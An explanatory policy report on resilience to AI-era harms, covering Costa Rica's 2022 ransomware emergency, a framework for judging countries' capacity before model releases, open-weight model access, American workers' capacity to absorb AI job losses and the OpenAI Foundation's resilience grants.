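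The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, should do more for organisations. From December 2027, it requires makers of most connected products to fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and to install security updates automatically by default where practical. Automatic updates are probably the most promising remedy for the short-staffed users in the patching example, because they require almost no work. They are harder to use on a hospital scanner or a water pump, because a bad update could stop the machine. Vendors will also pass on some of the cost through higher prices, and equipment already installed may stay in use for another decade.

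#### What basic practice can do

The evidence that basic security measures work is fairly strong. The NCSC's judgement about the autumn attacks supports them, and the British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. The controls include prompt updates, secure settings and limits on who can change a system. The figure probably overstates their effect, since organisations that seek a certificate are likely to be careful in other ways.

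Basic security practice can't stop an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. In October researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and several European governments took websites offline. Organisations that knew which of their systems used PHP still had a great advantage. Sabin reports that security teams spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed attack methods, many of which didn't work. An organisation with one technician would have had to guess which ones were real.

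Free tools help least in organisations whose main shortage is staff time. The American government offers utilities free scans that show which of their systems are visible from the internet, but it does not provide staff to act on the results. A useful free service for a small water company would include a person who logs in, changes the default passwords, turns on automatic updates and comes back a month later to check.

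## Countries with little capacity to defend themselves

A national government can be as short of security staff as a small water company. Costa Rica's was in the spring of 2022, when criminals attacked its finance ministry and then its hospitals. The case is useful because the country needed outside help to recover, and there is a record of what that help was and when it came. It is not a guide to how an AI-run attack would unfold, because people carried out the attacks, years before AI agents could run a campaign.

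### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

Conti, a Russian ransomware group, began attacking Costa Rica on 17 April 2022 and hit nearly 30 public institutions. It stole more than 672 gigabytes of data, according to CyberScoop's *White House announces $25 million in cybersecurity aid to Costa Rica*. The group demanded $10 million to keep the data private, then $20 million, but the government refused to pay. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency as one of his first acts.

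Costa Rica's government temporarily could not collect or check tax payments digitally, according to *Government of Costa Rica FAQ on the sovereign credit implications*, a credit-rating report. Customs systems also went down, delaying imports and exports. Defense One (2023) lists teachers' pay among the services disrupted. One estimate puts the losses from Conti's campaign above $125 million, or about $24 per resident.

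On 31 May a second group, Hive, attacked the Costa Rican Social Security Fund, which runs the public hospitals. *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas* (Leandro Ulloa, 2023) records the damage from inside one of these hospitals. The attackers damaged 847 of the fund's 996 servers and infected 9,600 of its 39,650 computers and other devices.

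Staff at a 77-bed hospital that serves about 50,000 people switched off every computer and went back to paper. Laboratory workers processed tests by hand, and the pharmacy filled prescriptions the next day. Surgeons did only day cases and urgent operations. Managers shared information over WhatsApp because they had no email.

The patient record, laboratory and pharmacy systems were working again by the end of August, three months after the attack. CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database, dates the end of the disruption to June, which is too early for at least this hospital. Q Costa Rica's *Conti’s Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era* reports that more than 30,000 medical appointments were rescheduled in the first two months. That figure doesn't show how many patients got worse while they waited.

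### Who paid for the rebuilding

American experts arrived soon after the attacks began, and Spain supplied a protective tool called microCLAUDIA. Money for rebuilding came much later.

| Date | Donor | What the donor announced |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | United States | $25 million for a national security operations centre, training, software and hardware |
| August 2023 | United States | $9.8 million over three years for a second centre, in the security ministry, by 2026 |
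| March 2026 | European Union | A first delivery of equipment for two laboratories, one for cyber intelligence and one for digital forensics |

The first row describes a plan, and Lawfare noted that Congress still had to approve it. The row draws on The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023) and Defense One. The second row is a military grant, described in U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023). Only the third row records a delivery of goods, which FIAP's *Costa Rica strengthens its cybersecurity with support from the European Union* (2026) places almost four years after Conti's attack.

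Costa Rica was well placed to get help. It was an upper-middle-income democracy that the White House called one of its "closest partners", and it was co-hosting an American summit on democracy when the $25 million was announced. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) reports that Albania, a NATO member, got $50 million after an attack linked to the Iranian state. That is roughly four times as much per resident. Donors seem to have considered their ties to the recipient and the identity of the attacker as well as need, so a poorer country without close ties to a donor can't count on similar help.

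Aid also didn't reach every weak point. In May 2023, a year after the emergency began, the national auditor, the Contraloría General de la República (2023), found that the health ministry still had no system for managing cybersecurity risks, even though the country's hospitals had already gone offline.

Pacheco (2026), in *Micitt*, reported that security incidents at public institutions had risen from 15 to 35 in a year. The rise doesn't prove that the rebuilding failed, because a government with a working operations centre will notice break-ins it would once have missed, and attacks were increasing in much of the world that autumn.

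### Releases judged by rich countries' defences

Before releasing a model, an AI company estimates how much harm people could do with it. That estimate depends on how well the people affected can withstand the harm. A company that assumes hospitals have backups and health services can contain an outbreak may reasonably conclude that the release is safe, but the model will also affect countries where neither is true.

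Some people who work on AI governance therefore argue that resilience in the countries that build frontier models doesn't justify companies releasing them carelessly. Adapting to powerful AI takes technical staff in essential services or the money to hire them, hospitals and supply chains that keep working in a crisis, and officials who can get a quick answer from an AI company. Most of these depend on institutions and trust, which a government can't build in a year or two even with enough money.

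Suppose a new AI model leads to 1,000 extra attacks on clinics in each of two countries. In the first, defences stop 98 per cent of the attacks, and each affected clinic takes three days to restore its systems. In the second, defences stop 80 per cent, and recovery takes 30 days. The first country loses 60 clinic-days and the second loses 6,000. A company that checked the model only against the first country's defences would miss about 99 per cent of the harm across the two countries.

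Some possible harms are less visible than a closed clinic. If thieves with AI tools kept breaking into a region's first digital bank, the bank might give up, and people would go on using cash. A foreign company could later sell the region a secure system, but local engineers would have lost the chance to learn how to build one. A new government facing a flood of AI-written propaganda in dozens of languages might have no contacts at the technology companies and resort to violence. Both scenarios are speculative, and they would unfold very differently in India, which has a large software industry, than in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

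The argument is harder to turn into a rule for releases. If a model had to be safe for the least protected country, companies could release almost nothing, and poor countries would lose the benefits along with everyone else. A more workable rule would require companies to count harm in every country and help pay for defences where a release increases the danger most.

### Defences that are easy to build, copy or buy

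An optimist could argue that poor countries don't need everything rich ones have, because some defences are simple enough for any government to build, others are easy to copy once invented, and the rest can be bought. Costa Rica's hospitals are a test of the first two claims.

The paper system at Ciudad Neily was easy to build because it needed only forms, portable X-ray machines and a few offline computers. It kept the emergency department and the wards open, so a well-rehearsed paper plan gives a poor country a real defence against ransomware. But the system was slow, and it couldn't retrieve a patient's history from a locked server. No equally cheap measure would be enough against an engineered pathogen.

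MicroCLAUDIA, the Spanish tool, was easy to copy. It prevents known kinds of ransomware from infecting a computer, and the health fund began installing it after Conti attacked other institutions. Leandro Ulloa found that every infected device either lacked the tool or had an outdated version. This suggests that the tool worked, although she doesn't report how many protected devices were switched on and exposed that night.

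The program could be copied instantly but took time to install. The fund had at most 44 days between the two attacks, so it would have needed to protect about 900 devices a day, including weekends. In July, staff were still correcting computer names so that the monitoring system in Spain could detect them. Software spreads easily to countries with enough technicians to install it, much as Covid-19 vaccines helped only where nurses could give them.

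Buying protection is often sensible, and a small government may be much safer renting its email from a large foreign company than running its own servers. But sellers of the most advanced AI, and their governments, can attach conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the United Arab Emirates, which has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. It still depends on American chips. A poorer buyer would have far less bargaining power. In June 2026, even paying customers in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's best models overnight.

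### Measuring a country's capacity

To take weaker countries into account, companies need a way to judge how weak those countries are. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes one, adapted from methods that governments use to assess how well a place would withstand a flood or an epidemic. It sorts indicators into three groups and initially applies them to two dangers.

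| Component | What it covers | Examples for cyberattacks | Examples for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health; hospital capacity; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering right after a shock | Response teams; security professionals; how many users install patches | Emergency plans; trained medics; stockpiles of medicine |
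| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the danger over years | Training of future specialists; security standards | Screening of DNA orders; long-term planning |

Vulnerability also includes measures relevant to both dangers, such as income per person, the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day, and tax revenue as a share of the economy. Users can fill in the framework with statistics, questionnaires or expert opinion, and report the result as a score or a label such as "high readiness".

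Some of the proposed indicators are rough. One estimates a country's supply of security professionals from its number of users on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. But a country could have plenty of web developers and nobody who can remove an intruder from a hospital network. National figures can also obscure how poorly equipped a district hospital like Ciudad Neily is when the capital is well equipped.

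Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, one of the easiest countries to study, and found gaps in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. They didn't attempt an overall score in this exploratory trial, and they found it hard to judge whether Australia was doing well enough because they had no agreed standard or scores from other countries. Much of the information was out of date. They found a useful index of health security, but no cybersecurity index that published its components in a usable form. Assessing Chad or Laos would be harder, and information about those countries matters most to a release decision.

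#### How a developer might use it

Gandhi and colleagues want AI companies to use such assessments before releasing a model. A model with some hacking ability may be less concerning in a country that copes well with cyberattacks. Where a country copes badly, the company might run extra tests or have the model refuse more requests. Governments could use the same results to decide where to spend money.

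Adjusting safeguards country by country would do little against cyberattacks. Conti was a Russian group, so a model that refused more requests from users in Costa Rica would not have hindered it. Safeguards have to apply where the attackers are, which in practice means everywhere. An assessment of Costa Rica would be more useful for deciding how strict the worldwide safeguards should be, how long to delay a release, or which governments to warn beforehand. Local safeguards make more sense against local misuse, such as fraud in a language that few people speak elsewhere.

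The paper names no company that has used the framework in a release decision, and Australia is its only test case. Two of the paper's four authors contributed while working at Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so at least some people in the industry know the idea. But Gandhi and colleagues say companies' current risk assessments rely heavily and narrowly on tests of the model itself. They also warn against leaving developers to decide which harms matter, and want affected communities to help choose. Project Glasswing had no known partners in Africa or Latin America in June, which suggests that current practice is far from including those communities.

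### The gap between rich and poor countries

General statistics give some idea of what an assessment of poorer countries would find. According to WHO, health spending in 2021 was about $4,000 a person in high-income countries and about $45 in low-income ones. This money pays for the staff and laboratories that would detect an unusual outbreak, whether or not AI was involved.

Cyber capacity is harder to compare by income. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted about 140 countries with a national team for responding to computer incidents in 2024, which left more than 50 without one. Having a team doesn't show much capacity, since it may consist of a few people with no authority over other ministries. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey, 15 per cent of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack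 on critical infrastructure, compared with 36 per cent in Africa and 42 per cent in Latin America. These are opinions, and memories of the cyberattacks on Costa Rica may have influenced the Latin American ones.

Money doesn't guarantee capacity either. Costa Rica's income was many times that of a typical low-income country when its hospitals went back to paper.

### Reasons the gap may matter less

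#### Countries that depend less on computers

A clinic that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to ransomware. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in high-income ones. Costa Rica's single digital health record improved care in normal times, but it gave ransomware attackers a way to disrupt every hospital at once.

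Lower exposure may therefore offset some of the weakness. Suppose the second country in the example is so little digitised that it attracts 100 extra attacks instead of 1,000. It would still lose 600 clinic-days, ten times as many as the first. To lose fewer than the first, it would have to attract fewer than ten extra attacks. The numbers are invented, but they show that exposure has to be very low to make up for slow recovery.

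The protection a country gets from keeping its systems on paper also fades as it develops. Governments in poor countries are moving tax, identity and payment systems online, often before they have anyone to defend those systems. Paper systems also don't protect a country against a pathogen.

#### AI as a substitute for scarce specialists

AI could help most in countries where security experts are scarcest. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work doesn't need a frontier model, including sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. They also estimate that developers could spend a few million dollars in 2026 to replicate a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Companies that monitor other organisations' networks say AI has cut their incident investigations from hours to minutes.

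Those companies already had trained investigators who could tell when the AI was wrong. A ministry without any would have to trust it. IBM's study of data breaches found that organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved more than $2 million per incident on average, but these organisations are probably also better run and better funded, so AI may not account for the whole saving. AI can let one competent technician do the work of several, which would be a large gain for a small country, but it is much less clear that AI can make up for having no competent technician at all.

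#### Models that nobody can switch off

A government that has downloaded an open-weight model can go on using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. This makes open models the obvious fallback for countries that can't afford the best closed ones or might lose access to them. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for what a state with little AI capability could build:

- Computing centres that run open or licensed models for the government and essential services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
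- Adapting an open model to a national language or a priority field would cost a few million dollars per model.
- Testing models and training people to run them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

Most governments could adapt a model, but the computing centres could cost more than the entire American package for Costa Rica. Even a single copy of the best open model, China's Kimi K3, needs more memory than most single AI servers have. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each.

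Political decisions could also cut off access to these models. In July there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a signed statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained models and the means to run them, in case the download sites close.

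The same openness helps attackers, as the autumn's criminals showed. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that a developer can't recall a model after publishing it and that users can remove its safeguards. Anyone can also run it in countries that had no say in its release. They propose tiered access, in which developers would publish a model openly only after showing that this was safe enough, and would give vetted researchers limited access to riskier models. They accept that this could leave most of the world without the most capable models.

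Criminals can use an open model the day it is released, while a hospital in a poor country may need a year to find the money, hardware and staff to use it. A release would be fairer if developers gave poorer governments some of these resources in advance. Özcan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, urging developers to help communities adopt existing open models instead of only publishing ever more powerful ones.

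### From pledges to working defences

International funds could pay for such preparation. The World Bank has had a multi-donor trust fund for cybersecurity since 2021. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. Such a fund can protect people only after donors contribute and ministries use the money to hire staff and buy equipment.

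Aid to Costa Rica shows how hard it is to trace the money that far. The two American announcements cover $34.8 million in planned aid, or nearly $7 per resident, but don't record any payments. The European equipment was meant to strengthen the science ministry's security operations centre, so the centre existed by March 2026. Donors could show results by publishing what they had paid, what was running and how many of the trained staff still worked for the government.

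Those staff are the hardest part to sustain. The American grant for the second centre covers three years, but the centre will have to pay its analysts for as long as it operates, and private firms can usually offer them more. Donors can also change their minds, as the United States did in January 2025, when it paused most of its foreign aid within hours of a new president taking office. Governments that had planned around American money had no say in the decision.

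## Workers who can and cannot absorb an AI job loss

Gandhi and colleagues proposed scoring countries by how well they could cope with an attack. Manning and Aguirre (2026), of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, scored American occupations in a similar way in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* They estimated how well workers in 356 occupations, which employ about 96 per cent of the US workforce, could recover from losing their jobs. Workers in the jobs most exposed to AI mostly have more savings and better prospects than average. But about 6.1 million people, mainly clerks and secretaries, have highly exposed jobs and few of those advantages.

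### How the index works

A job's exposure score is roughly the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. A task counts in full if a chatbot is enough, and as half if someone would first have to build extra software around the model. A highly exposed job won't necessarily disappear. A tax preparer who works twice as fast might be laid off, or might take on twice as many clients.

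Manning and Aguirre combined four measures of adaptive capacity for each occupation:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus debts such as credit card balances.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the job's skills and activities match those of other jobs, with more weight on jobs that employ many people or that the government expects to grow.
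- **Local labour market:** how densely workers are concentrated in the places where people in the occupation live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

They based these choices on studies of earlier job losses. For example, Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

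Each measure becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an occupation differs from the average. The index then ranks occupations by

(z_savings + z_skills + z_density − z_age) / 4.

A score of 75 per cent means that the average worker in the occupation has more capacity to absorb a job loss than three-quarters of American workers. Because the score gives each factor equal weight, large savings can make up for an older workforce.

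### Why the most exposed workers are often better prepared

Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more adaptive capacity, or ability to absorb a job loss, because language models are good at the writing, analysis and programming done in well-paid desk jobs. By contrast, poor people are often the most exposed to floods and landslides. The correlation between AI exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Savings account for much of this. Their correlation with exposure is 0.59, compared with only 0.23 for transferable skills.

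About 37.1 million Americans work in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to absorb a job loss, and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
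| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97% | 79,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and assistants, except legal and executive | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

Financial analysts and office clerks are equally exposed to AI but are near opposite ends of the scale for capacity to absorb a job loss. A list of jobs by exposure alone would not show this difference.

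The three clerical occupations in the table account for about 5 million of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86 per cent of the 6.1 million are women. Vulnerable workers make up the largest share of employment in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many administrative staff. But the share varies little, and is between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent in nine-tenths of metropolitan and smaller urban areas. A programme that helped only the worst-affected towns would therefore miss most vulnerable workers.

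The total of 6.1 million depends on the cutoff. The nearly one million receptionists score 30 per cent and just miss the bottom quarter. Counting every highly exposed occupation that scores 30 per cent or less would raise the total to about 7.4 million. Averages also hide differences within an occupation. In an example from Manning and colleagues, the index gives the same high score to a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience and to a 56-year-old network architect who has spent his career at one small firm in a smaller market.

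### Can past layoffs predict AI layoffs?

Most of the evidence behind the index comes from events such as factory closures, when one employer shed staff while others kept hiring. AI could affect many related jobs at once. An office clerk might normally move into reception work or insurance claims, but those jobs are highly exposed too. The skills measure doesn't account for this, because it gives possible new jobs the same weight whether or not AI can do their tasks.

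Manning and colleagues accept that the index is most informative when job losses are fairly isolated. They also report that exposure and capacity still rise together when the index is built in many other ways. That answers doubts about their formula, but not about whether AI layoffs will resemble earlier ones. A better defence of the index is that savings pay the rent whatever caused the layoff. Even if AI made everyone's skills less transferable, an analyst with a year's expenses saved would be safer than a clerk with no savings.

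The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou raised a different problem in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), which commented on an earlier draft. He drew on research that he and his colleagues had done on American workers from 1980 to 2010. Some technologies increased demand for an occupation but still reduced the earnings of people already in it, while newcomers gained. The losses were larger for older workers and for those who earned more than their peers in the same job, probably because their pay depended on skills that were hard to use elsewhere. A highly paid professional's savings may therefore overstate how well she could absorb a job loss.

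Early evidence from Goldman Sachs also complicates the finding that AI-exposed workers are better at adapting. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

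Savings may explain some of the delay, since people who have them can wait for a better job, but few people would choose to stay unemployed for a year. Clerks may account for much of the difference, or employers may want fewer people with exposed skills of any kind. The second explanation would mean the index is too optimistic about professionals. Goldman thought it was too early to judge the effects of education and location, but its figures support the index on age. Among people who lost exposed jobs, those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, while younger people took about three weeks longer.

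### Is AI displacing workers yet?

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and found no economy-wide displacement. But by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This was mainly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than laying more off.

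Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in previous summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change this result.

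Both studies could be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that, since November 2022, employment of young people had fallen by about 11 per cent in the more exposed jobs and grown by about 10 per cent in the others, which together produce the 19 per cent gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A graduate who can't get a job as a junior programmer and works in a restaurant instead adds to this gap without becoming unemployed.

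It is less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI may have worsened an existing decline.

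If the main harm so far is that fewer young people are getting first jobs, the index is a poor guide to who is being harmed, because it estimates how people would cope with losing a job. Unemployment insurance also leaves out people who have never had one.

### What a laid-off American can claim

American unemployment insurance pays people part of their old wages while they look for work. Employers fund most of it through a tax, and each state sets its own rules. In 2025, only 28 per cent of unemployed Americans received it, according to Chiarenza's *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?*, an article for the Federal Reserve's community development staff. The share ranged from 52 per cent in Minnesota to 8 per cent in Florida.

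Many of the other 72 per cent were never eligible. The scheme generally excludes people who quit, freelancers and gig workers, and anyone without enough recent earnings, which includes most new graduates. A laid-off secretary with a steady work history would usually have earned enough, so the vulnerable clerical group should have better access than the national figure suggests.

Eligible people don't always claim, however. The St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026) estimates that between 1996 and 2016 the share of eligible people who collected benefits ranged from 45 to 88 per cent across states. Some of those who didn't collect had probably found work quickly, and others may have given up on the process, as some flood victims in Houston did. Chiarenza reports that 20 states offer the application only in English. When Federal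 Reserve researchers called the state agencies, in 26 states they either waited more than half an hour or never reached a person.

Nationally, unemployment benefits replace about 40 per cent of earnings, but caps lower that share for people with high salaries. California pays half of a worker's previous wage for up to 26 weeks, with a limit of $450 a week, according to *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026). A clerk who earned $800 a week would get $400, or 50 per cent, while a software developer who earned $3,000 would get 15 per cent. Unlike disaster loans in Houston, this formula favours the worker with fewer resources, provided she qualifies.

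The state where the clerk lives matters even more than her wage. Florida pays unemployment benefits of at most $275 a week for 12 weeks, as The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports. She could collect up to $3,300 there, compared with up to $10,400 in California.

### Retraining and the trade programme

Retraining helps some people, but fewer than politicians tend to imply. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combined 56 randomised American studies and found that for every 100 people offered a place, two or three more ended up in work than would have otherwise. The estimate includes people who turned down the place or dropped out, so the effect on those who finished a course may be larger. The gain is still small compared with the losses if AI eliminates a large share of clerical jobs.

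Retraining results may be better for exposed workers. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, covers 1.9 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 and compares trainees with similar jobseekers who received only help with their search. Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed jobs by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–2024 the gain was $3,000, mostly because people moved into less exposed work. These trainees often resembled the vulnerable group. The Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among their most common previous jobs. But people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't, and matching on age or past wages can't fully correct for that.

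*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a paper on Google DeepMind's website, reports worse results for the same federal programme. In 23 million participation records from 2017 to 2023, it finds that people rarely moved into less automatable work and that many returned to their old field. The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. The DeepMind paper scores jobs by how routine their tasks are, an older measure that language models have made less reliable, and its records include people who received job-search help but no training.

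The United States has also tried basing help for workers on why they lost their jobs. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for people displaced by imports. The programme offered training and longer income support, but workers had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs. In *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), Jacob Leibenluft concludes that it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. The programme's authority to approve new groups of workers lapsed in 2022.

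Under an AI version, it would probably be harder to prove why a job was lost. A closed factory and a new supplier in Mexico leave records, but an office that uses a chatbot and doesn't replace two departing secretaries leaves very few. Employers gave AI as the reason for about 120,000 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count that Lichtenberg cites. If help depended on the employer's stated reason, former staff could receive it or miss out because of how the company described the cuts.

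### Workers in countries without a safety net

The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, estimates that 52.4 per cent of the world's people had at least one social protection benefit in 2023, leaving 3.8 billion with none. *World Social Protection*, a summary of the agency's 2024–26 report, puts coverage at 85.9 per cent in high-income countries and 9.7 per cent in low-income ones.

Even these figures overstate protection against losing a job. The measure in Our World in Data's *Share covered by at least one social protection benefit* (2026) includes benefits for children, older people and people with disabilities, so someone who receives only a child benefit counts as covered. Low-income countries have fewer office jobs for AI to replace, which limits their exposure for now. But a bank clerk in Kampala who lost her job would probably have to live on savings or help from relatives.

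### Whom the proposals would reach

Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. The trade programme included a version for workers aged 50 and over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. It paid half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A secretary who went from $900 a week to $700 would have received $100 a week. Many displaced workers could use this help. Lichtenberg reports that among long-serving workers who lost full-time jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found new ones, only 49 per cent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey.

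Broader unemployment benefits would help people who are still looking for work. During the pandemic in 2020, Congress temporarily extended benefits to the self-employed, contractors and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving them rose to as much as 88 per cent, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. New graduates have no previous wage to replace, so covering them would take another change, probably a flat payment. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the American workers' rights group NELP, argues that governments can prepare without knowing how fast AI will displace people. That seems right, since a state can simplify its forms and answer its phones before a crisis, and this would help people however they lost their jobs.

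Shares in AI profits would reach far more people. The Next Web (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund that AI companies would partly finance. According to *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence*, the fund could pay all citizens directly, whatever their wealth.

| Person | Wage insurance | Broader unemployment benefits | Shares in AI profits |
|---|---|---|---|
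| Clerk who takes a lower-paid job | Yes | Only until she starts it | A small payment |
| Clerk who can't find work | No | Yes, until the time limit | A small payment |
| Graduate whom nobody hires | No | Only if the rules drop the work requirement | A small payment |
| Worker in another country | No | No | No |

The payments from a fund are small because everyone gets one. If a fund distributed $100 billion a year among 340 million people, each would receive about $294. The same money divided among the 6.1 million vulnerable workers would come to about $16,400 each, though most of them still have their jobs and may keep them. A fund makes more sense if AI eventually reduces wages across the economy, because it would then be hard to tell who had been displaced. Longer unemployment benefits and a top-up on wages in her next job would help a clerk laid off next year much more than a payment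 from a fund.

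## Who pays for AI resilience and who chooses

Someone has to pay for wage insurance, classroom air filters and security staff for small councils. One of the largest pledges comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. The Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, whose models add to some of the dangers the grants are meant to reduce.

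### The Foundation's plan

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he compares AI with fire and electricity. Fire destroyed cities until people developed safer materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders until engineers added insulation and circuit breakers, Underwriters Laboratories began testing products, and the National Electrical Code set standards. Public investment then brought power to places the market had left out. He thinks AI needs similar institutions, built in years instead of decades.

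His examples are good, but charity played little part in them. Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they were paying for fire damage. Cities and states made the electrical code binding by writing it into law, so builders had to pay for safe wiring. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, and federal loans helped connect the rest.

The programme has four areas:

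- **Biology:** keeping dangerous materials from attackers, spotting outbreaks early, and improving protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medicines.
- **Cybersecurity:** protecting critical systems, especially those of organisations with fewer resources.
- **Model safety:** independent testing of AI models and research on keeping them under human control.
- **Young people:** research on how AI affects their learning, relationships and development.

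Zaremba reasons that large companies can pay for their own cyber defences, so the Foundation should spend "significant resources" on others that can't adopt new defences as quickly. The autumn's attacks suggest this is the right group to help. But he doesn't say what share of the money that group will get, and his promise covers only cybersecurity.

The Foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion over the year on AI resilience, disease research, jobs and community programmes. Its $25 billion pledge covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, and has no published timetable. The $130 million is about 13 per cent of the year's planned spending and 0.5 per cent of the pledge.

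### Where the money has gone

One resilience grant with a named recipient gives $17.2 million to SecureBio, an American non-profit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Its laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect an engineered virus that isn't on any list of known pathogens. The grant is meant to cut the time between sample and result from fourteen days to three within a year, and to extend the swab programme to three more cities. If infections doubled every three days, a warning eleven days sooner would come when the outbreak was about a thirteenth as large.

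A published warning could help people everywhere, but it could help most where health services have masks, tests and staff ready. SecureBio says a system able to protect a whole country would need far more money.

It is harder to tell who received the rest. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's June essay as the latest news on AI resilience. The Foundation has published more about its community grants. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported awards to 208 organisations, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million for 163. Every recipient in both rounds is in the United States. Grants in the second round average about $307,000, and recipients can spend the money as they like, including on work that doesn't involve AI. These grants support local services,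 arts and journalism, so they may help communities adapt without protecting them from a cyberattack or a pathogen.

OpenAI has separate programmes of its own, which people often confuse with the Foundation's.

| Programme, 2026 | Value | What recipients get | Who can benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy grants (August) | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Cash and use of OpenAI's models | 14 projects in the US, the EU, Brazil, Singapore and South Korea |
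| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (September) | $1 billion | Subsidised cyber models, training and support | Essential services, starting in the US |

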